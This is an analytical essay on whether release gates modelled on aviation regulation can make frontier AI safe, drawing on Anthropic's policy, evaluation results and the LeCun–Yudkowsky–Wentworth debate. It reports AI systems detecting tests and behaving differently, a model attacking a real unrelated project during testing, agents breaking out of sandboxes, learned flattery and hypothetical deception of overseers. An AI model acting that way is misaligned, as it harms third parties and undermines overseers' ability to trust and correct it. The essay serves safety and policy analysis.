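Some critics want AI companies to stop rather than slow down. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) replies to such critics that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are so great. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

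### What tests can tell a gatekeeper

Most of Anthropic's thresholds are described in words, whereas an aircraft regulator can compare a calculated failure rate with a permitted one. The lowest threshold covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy does not quantify significant help or set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed the threshold.

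The threshold for automating AI research is more precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if computing power and methods each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed would make it 81-fold a year.

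Even this threshold has been hard to define. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026. It decided that the second test would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In February it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the threshold, but said that this conclusion required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

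Searching for jailbreaks has the same weakness as other tests for rare failures. Before Fable's release, testers spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. If they spent 3,000 hours, the rule of three would let them be 95% confident only that similar testing finds one less than once per 1,000 hours on average, and a few hundred skilled attackers could put in 1,000 hours within a week. This estimate is rough because it assumes that attackers are about as good as the testers and search at random. But it fits Anthropic's expectation that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which is why the company also monitors use and keeps customers' data for 30 days.

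Unlike an airliner cabin in a water tank, a language model may detect from the way a task is written that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of safety tests. When researchers suppressed the network activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Good test results may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in real use. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests.

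One solution is to make tests more realistic, but realistic tests can be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was real did not make an attack less likely.

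Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. They may have become safer or just better at spotting tests, and the attack rate alone is not enough to tell which. Rowe and Martin could put their polyoma experiment in a sealed laboratory without changing how the mice would react. Cutting a model off from the internet also makes a test safer, but it can give the model a clue that the situation is artificial.

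### Models at work inside the company

A gate at public release does not prevent harm from a model that its developer is already using internally. Amodei says that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. An experimental jet engine on a test stand can hurt the people near it, but it does not help design the next engine. An AI model used inside a company might help develop later models, and its mistakes or deliberate sabotage could affect their training and the tests meant to show whether they are safe.

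Anthropic's policy identifies this as a risk that could lead to a later catastrophe. Its Risk Reports cover an internal model if it seems to pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, or if the company uses it for large-scale research without human direction. Once Anthropic decides that an internal model poses these greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Williams and Freund welcome this and say that no other leading AI company explains such decisions in a structured way. But Anthropic may already be using the model by the time anyone outside the company learns about it.

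The 14-day wait is a small gate on internal use that covers only capabilities research. A company could still use a new model to write ordinary software or work on safety from the first day.

### Who can say no

In the United States, three states have passed laws on frontier AI models, and none requires a developer to get permission before releasing one. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days, and regularly summarize the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The maximum fine for a first violation is a million dollars, according to The Paypers (2026), a business news site. Illinois will require yearly independent audits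 from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

Legislators had tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have banned companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature approved a similar ban in 2025, but changes negotiated by the governor removed it from the bill.

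Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from August 2026. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so the system resembles aviation regulation with airworthiness directives but no type certification.

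On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security that set up a clearinghouse for government agencies to share information about software flaws. Anthropic afterwards promised to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities important to national security, and to work with other companies on a voluntary standard. But when officials wanted to stop Fable ten days after the order, they used export controls.

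*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published the same month, proposes a permanent gate modelled on the FAA. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would need outside testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or private organisations it authorised could do the testing. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. By November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well.

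In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 people who work at AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

One objection to Amodei's plan is that it could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the agency meant to regulate them. Anthropic wrote the proposal and intends to spend heavily on promoting it. Compulsory testing would burden a new competitor more than it would burden Anthropic, although the computing-power threshold would exempt small companies. Private testers might also depend on developers for income. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and still did not understand MCAS. These are good reasons for the government to choose the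 testers and pay them from a common fund, but weaker reasons to leave release decisions to the companies, which have an even stronger conflict of interest.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this second point about the proposal Amodei added in September for independent monitors inside AI companies. Amodei compared the monitors to bank supervisors. Karpf answers that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them up, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He notes that Amodei's worries had not delayed Anthropic's stock market flotation.

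A second objection is that an American gate would hold back American companies while China caught up. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that could find the same flaws as Fable, comes from a Chinese company, which Washington cannot order to withdraw it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as restricting chip sales. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an agreement with China. The objection is therefore much weaker against a few weeks of testing than against a long delay, which a single country probably could not sustain.

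The hardest problem is that the tests may not be good enough to support a decision. The FAA can refuse an aircraft for failing a specific rule, and that rule is based on decades of experience with similar aircraft. An AI regulator would often have to decide from ambiguous results, produced by a model that might have recognised the test. Depending on how strict it was, it would either block many safe models or approve whatever the companies submitted. Lifland expects disputes over such judgements to be unavoidable for now, but would still let the government block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

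## Can gates work for AI systems that do not exist yet?

Regulators who doubted the safety of Claude Fable 5 could test it, but nobody can test a superintelligence because nobody has built one. Yann LeCun thinks this makes it pointless to work urgently on controlling one. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on neural networks. He was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded.

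### The turbojet argument

In May 2024 Jan Leike, a researcher leaving OpenAI, wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes Yann LeCun's reply that nobody yet had even "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat. LeCun compared Leike to someone in 1925 (1920 or 1930 in other versions) demanding a way to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers over oceans at nearly the speed of sound. According to Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he added that making such aircraft safe would have been difficult before the turbojet existed.

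LeCun gave a fuller version in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. In his account, turbojets became reliable through decades of fine-tuning, and nobody discovered a general principle for making them safe. He said engine makers have no separate group for turbojet safety because a better engine is a safer one. He expects AI to develop the same way. He thinks early systems will be about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot, and that engineers will add guardrails as they make the systems smarter, correcting the ones they get wrong.

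In TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun ridiculed the idea that anyone would switch on an untested superintelligence, comparing it to building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it without a test flight and hoping that it did not blow up. TIME's editors noted that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers, which is an understatement, since jet airliner accidents have killed tens of thousands. LeCun accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt people, as mistakes with cars and aircraft have, but not that they could wipe out humanity.

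The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody has a design for superhuman AI, so there is nothing yet to make safe.
2. AI will improve gradually, with no sudden leap to superintelligence.
3. People will notice the failures and survive them.
4. Nobody will put an untested system where it could do enormous harm.

The lack of a design is a reason to wait. The other premises matter more in the long run because they are reasons to expect refinement to work once a design exists.

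LeCun's account of the turbojet leaves out most of the gating. Engineers did refine the engines for decades, but regulators also made the engines pass tests, limited how far from an airport aircraft using them could fly, and sometimes grounded those aircraft. Since 2024, American rules have also required companies that both design and build airliners or their engines to run a formal safety management system. But in one talk, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compared AI with aircraft that careful engineering and regulation made safe.

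### Is there really no design?

The year matters in LeCun's comparison because the first turbojet ran in 1937, seventeen years after 1920 but only seven after 1930. In the 2024 interview he expected human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer, while Digital Watch reports a more optimistic five to ten years. If the shorter estimate is right, the present corresponds to a year between 1927 and 1932. By 1930 a well-read engineer could already have predicted several of the ways turbojets would fail.

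LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in every field. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that making today's language models larger will not be enough. A language model produces its answer piece by piece without searching for the best one. According to Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun also thinks these models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. AMI Labs is building systems around a "world model", which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action.

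This is a problem for the turbojet argument, because refinement works when the lessons of one design carry over to the next. If superhuman AI needs a new architecture, experience with language models may help about as much as experience with piston engines helped the first jet mechanics, who found that some of it misled them. If larger language models turn out to be enough, the basic design already exists and people can start making it safe now. LeCun could answer that the new systems will begin small and build up their own record. That is reasonable, but the long record of today's chatbots would then be weak evidence that his systems will be safe.

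He has also undermined the first premise himself, by proposing a way to make these future systems safe.

### Guardrails by construction

LeCun calls his proposal objective-driven AI. Faced with a task, the system would consider many possible actions, use its world model to predict the result of each, and score each result by how well it completed the task. It would reject any action whose predicted result broke a guardrail. Suppose W(s, a) is the predicted result of taking action a in situation s, C is the cost of that result (lower is better), and G is a number that is above zero whenever a result breaks a guardrail. The system then looks for the action that gives

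the smallest C(W(s, a)), provided that G(W(s, a)) ≤ 0

A clever user can sometimes talk a language model out of a refusal, because the model has only learned a tendency to refuse. LeCun's design would improve on this by blocking any action that fails the check, whatever the user says. In 2024 LeCun agreed with critics that language models are not controllable, though he now says developers can adjust them to avoid dangerous answers.

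But the check applies to the predicted result, and the real one may differ. The prediction could be wrong, or G might not measure what people care about. The Cruise car in San Francisco followed a usually sensible rule for side impacts, but it had misclassified the collision.

Searching through more plans can make such errors more dangerous. If a world model misclassifies one harmful plan in 10,000 as safe, a search that considers a million harmful plans will let about a hundred through. Some of those may also score highest, because ignoring people's safety can be a quick way to finish a task.

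LeCun accepts that designing guardrails will not be simple and that nobody will have a mathematical proof of safety. He compares the work to writing laws. People find loopholes in laws too, but the police and judges who enforce laws are about as intelligent as the people who exploit the loopholes. Humans supervising a superintelligence would be less intelligent than the system they supervise.

LeCun also argues that an intelligent machine would have no desire to dominate, because that desire belongs to social species. Orangutans, he says, are clever but solitary and do not want to dominate anyone. Many AI safety researchers reply that the danger does not depend on such a desire, because money, computing power and control over its own off switch would help a system pursue almost any goal. LeCun answers that people have every incentive to build submissive machines. They do, but strong incentives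 do not guarantee a safe design, since Boeing had them too and two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed.

### How the loop can break

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, starts from a premise LeCun would accept, that humanity will probably survive if people can see the problems with AI and keep fixing them. He concludes that others in the field should concentrate on the cases where this process fails. Two such cases were already well known. AI might improve so suddenly that the first system after the jump had to be right, or a system might behave well only to deceive the people watching it. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic failures are more likely.

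People can train a system to hide its problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers remove the messages but leave the errors, and the executive's reports look better. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, has the same flaw. People rate a model's answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. This removes the mistakes that raters notice and can reward the ones they miss. In one experiment, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the ball.

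Another problem is not knowing what to look for. Someone might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator, find that it works, and publish the plans without asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Asking other AIs for warnings would help only if people could check the answers. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says it lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, and the obvious experiment is dangerous.

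Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and slowly poisoned the public. He says that only decades of large-scale use could have revealed the problem, but some people saw the danger early. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a New Jersey refinery, and the next year the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned of slow, widespread lead poisoning. The manufacturer suspended sales, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The gate failed because the committee treated the lack of proven harm to the public as a reason to go ahead. The example is therefore better evidence for strict gates than for the claim that nobody could have known.

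The last failure on Wentworth's list comes from an essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback. Trial and error can teach a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but it cannot easily teach a system to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. A system that practises on the measurable goal may become very good at persuasion without getting better at this kind of help.

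One commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth draws too sharp a line between cases where the loop works and cases where it fails. The commenter argued that training from feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still prevent a disaster. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the obvious problems anyway, because customers complain about them, and that safety researchers should work on the rest. He put the chance that iteration alone will fail to align human-level AI at close to 100%.

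The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users supports part of each position. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. The company had optimised a measure of approval and got flattery, much as Wentworth would predict. Users noticed quickly, but they might have missed milder flattery.

### The attempt that nobody can repeat

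Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a more basic objection. In a 2022 essay he argued that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try", because a failure would kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argue that engineers can run as many experiments as they like before an AI is able to overpower humanity, but their method has to work once it is able to, under different conditions.

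Yudkowsky and Soares compare building a superintelligence to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. The Mars Polar Lander shows how such a machine can fail even when every part does what its designers specified. NASA survived that loss and landed a closely related spacecraft, Phoenix, on Mars in 2008. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would get a second chance with a superintelligence.

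This is a problem of test relevance, in the sense used for the Comet. A weak AI may behave well because it has no chance of seizing power. Testing directly for the dangerous behaviour would mean giving a capable system a real chance to seize power, which is as unacceptable as releasing a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads. Researchers can stage a false opportunity instead, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

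LeCun replies that there will never be one decisive machine. He predicts that many groups will build AI, discoveries will spread quickly, and well-behaved systems will police any that go rogue. As an example of this spread, he cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, which he says others reproduced within three months.

This argument relies on redundancy, like a second engine, and it holds only if the defenders fail independently. If three defensive systems each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one attack in a thousand. But if one attack in fifty exploits a weakness they share, all three will miss at least one in fifty. Shared weaknesses seem likely because AI companies use similar data and training methods. Defence may also be harder than attack. Many friendly AIs could help develop a vaccine, but people would still have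 to manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread.

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky is more persuasive. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn useful things from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can build small examples of deceptive AI, test ways to detect it and measure how far they are from understanding what happens inside a model. He thinks the real difficulty is that nothing will force anyone to solve these problems. A company can keep building more capable AI without having solved alignment, whereas a jet engine that keeps breaking cannot enter airline service. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder.

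If Christiano is right, a gate has to create pressure that developers would not otherwise face, and it has to come early. The first test flight of a dangerous jet risks only its crew and the people underneath, so a regulator can wait for the results before allowing passengers on board. But a superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as its developers run it, so a gate would have to control the steps leading up to it, such as the size of the next training run and how the company uses the resulting model internally.

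### Could a very careful group succeed?

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, imagines such an attempt in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. He starts with an AI whose thousands of copies work together like a team of exceptionally clever people. Its developers have trained it, imperfectly, to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. They can read its reasoning, examine its internal workings and set traps to catch bad behaviour. Harms asks whether they could refine it step by step until it is fully corrigible.

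Harms thinks that trying this would be reckless and would probably fail, but not that it is certain to. He gives rough odds for three dangers: a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the attempt, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that the developers' own confusion about what they want does. If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.1125, or about 11%

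The result depends heavily on the guesses. Lowering them to 10%, 30% and 40% raises the chance of success to 38%, and raising them to 50%, 80% and 90% lowers it to 1%. The calculation also assumes that the dangers are independent. If they tended to occur together, the chance of success could be as high as 30%. Harms presents the calculation as thinking aloud, and it is most useful for showing how several moderate risks can add up to a large one.

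Harms expects a nearly corrigible AI to search its own reasoning for signs of scheming and report them. Wentworth, who had prompted the essay, objects that training can only reward reports for looking like the result of such a search, and that faking them may be easier than doing the search. More generally, he thinks people who measure something easy in place of something hard are usually wrong about how the two are related.

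Harms compares the problem to teaching algebra. A student who answers one question correctly may have cheated or memorised a trick. If the student goes on to solve harder problems alone and write essays on the principles, it is reasonable to say the student understands algebra. Harms admits the comparison has an obvious weakness, because an AI might know it is being watched and have a reason to pretend. The developers could try to make some copies of the AI believe nobody was watching, but they could never be sure they had succeeded.

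The Comet supports Wentworth's warning. De Havilland thought it was measuring how long a cabin would last, but earlier tests had strengthened the section it used. The Farnborough water tank test shows that a better measurement can correct a bad one. But that test came only after a second crash, and the developers Harms describes might not get a second chance.

### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject the idea of a single critical moment for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that a new AI method changes the world only after companies turn it into products and people and organisations then change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades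 too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

This would give people time to find failures. An AI that took its instructions too literally would cause trouble in minor jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of important ones. One of their examples is a tool that the American company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside study in 2021 found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience over trying to prevent every danger in advance, and they worry that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

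Their account fits hospitals and factories well but AI companies badly, because a developer can start using a new model as soon as it is ready, without waiting for customers to reorganise. Hackers don't have to wait for a cautious institution either. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection in automated research and cyberattacks, the two areas where AI developers now worry most about speed.

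Narayanan and Kapoor disagree less than it seems with people who expect faster progress. In late 2025 they published a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI becoming superhuman within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger AI, and that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon that was likely.

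### Twelve months and five

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) takes a position between LeCun's and Yudkowsky's. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones. Lessons from today's models should therefore carry over, and safety methods that show no sign of working now will probably not work later. Like LeCun, Barak expects no single moment at which human-level AI arrives. But he draws the less comforting conclusion that there will be no pause between the arrival of AI that can do safety research and the widespread use of powerful AI.

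Barak also doubts that AI will become safe without deliberate effort. Aviation had strong reasons to become safe, yet it took about fifty years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold. "We don't have 50 years," he wrote in January 2025, when he expected human-level AI within two to four years.

A hundredfold improvement over fifty years means the risk halved about every seven and a half years. At that rate, it would fall by only 31% in four years and 60% in ten. Safety is also harder to measure for AI than for flights, which either land safely or do not, because a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence.

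ETOPS, the staged permission for long twin-engine flights, is a more exact comparison because each of its first two steps normally requires an airline to have 12 months of experience. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later, on 9 November. At that pace the company would replace its model twice within a year, so no version would be in service long enough to qualify even for the first step. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is between a sixth and a quarter of those 12 months.

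Hours of use count as well as calendar time. ETOPS approval also normally depends on 250,000 engine-hours of service. If a million people each used a chatbot for an hour a day, it would reach that total in six hours. Companies can also correct software for every user at once. So five months may be more than enough for common and visible faults, and LeCun is right that refinement can be very fast.

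It is much less useful for rare or slow ones. By the rule of three, five months without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about seven catastrophes a year. At this pace, a company would release sixty versions of a model in the twenty-five years it took to build the case against DDT. Investigations also take time. The UK AI Security Institute published its analysis of the July hacking incident in October, only a month before the next version came out.

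The FAA shortens the ETOPS periods for airlines with equivalent experience, and an AI regulator could do the same for a model that closely resembled the one before. But there is no agreed measure of how similar two models are. Without one, a developer would have the same incentive Boeing had with the 737 MAX to describe a large change as a small one. A regulator could instead require a fixed period of restricted use for each new model and extend it if the model behaved in ways its developer had not predicted.

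### What would count as evidence

We can already check some of LeCun's premises against current AI. Progress has been fairly gradual so far, though with jumps. Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, which was a large step but not a leap to superintelligence. Gradual change can still have sudden effects. For example, reducing the Jumo 004 jet engine's top speed by only 3% was part of the cure for its breaking turbine blades.

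People have also noticed many failures and survived all of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun calling such incidents "totally preventable". He says the agents did exactly what people had asked and blames the "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed computer environments that should have contained them.

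LeCun may well be right that the sandbox failures were preventable. But the 737 MAX crashes were preventable too, and the companies that built the leaky sandboxes are the ones he expects to build good guardrails. If an agent can do what people ask and still break into another company, its instructions left something out, which is one of the problems on Wentworth's list. The incidents also provide little evidence about whether people would survive the failure of a much more capable system, because current AI is too weak to test that.

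The premise that nobody will put an untested system where it could do great harm has held only in some cases. Anthropic withheld Mythos and delayed its next training run, but both decisions were voluntary. Companies can also use new models internally before outsiders have examined them. LeCun's comparison to a jet full of passengers fits poorly here because the people at risk from a dangerous AI, unlike passengers, would not have chosen to take that risk.

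LeCun has said he is waiting for a credible design for a system that understands the physical world. By his own reasoning, serious work on controlling superhuman AI should begin once someone has such a design, and AMI Labs is trying to produce one. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that, outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, as 박 reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). But mathematics and software are the skills an AI would need most to speed up AI research, so it would be risky to wait for a robot that can do housework.

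Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth would not accept a long record of good behaviour from weaker systems as proof that a more powerful one is safe. Their arguments imply that only a real understanding of what happens inside a model could show that it would still behave well once it was powerful enough to misbehave successfully. Their position is therefore hard to refute by experiment, but that alone does not make it wrong. Similarly, de Havilland's critics would have been right to reject its 16,000 successful test cycles, because they were run on the wrong test section.

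Advance predictions would be a fairer test for both sides. Before training a new model, a developer could publish a forecast, based only on earlier models, of how the new one will behave when it has an opportunity to deceive its overseers or escape their control. Outside testers would then check the forecast. Repeated failures would be strong evidence against LeCun and Barak, because they would show that lessons did not carry over even from one version to the next. Successes would support their view more slowly, since ten correct forecasts in a row would take more than four years at the current pace and, by the formula Littlewood and Strigini use, would still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next one would be wrong.
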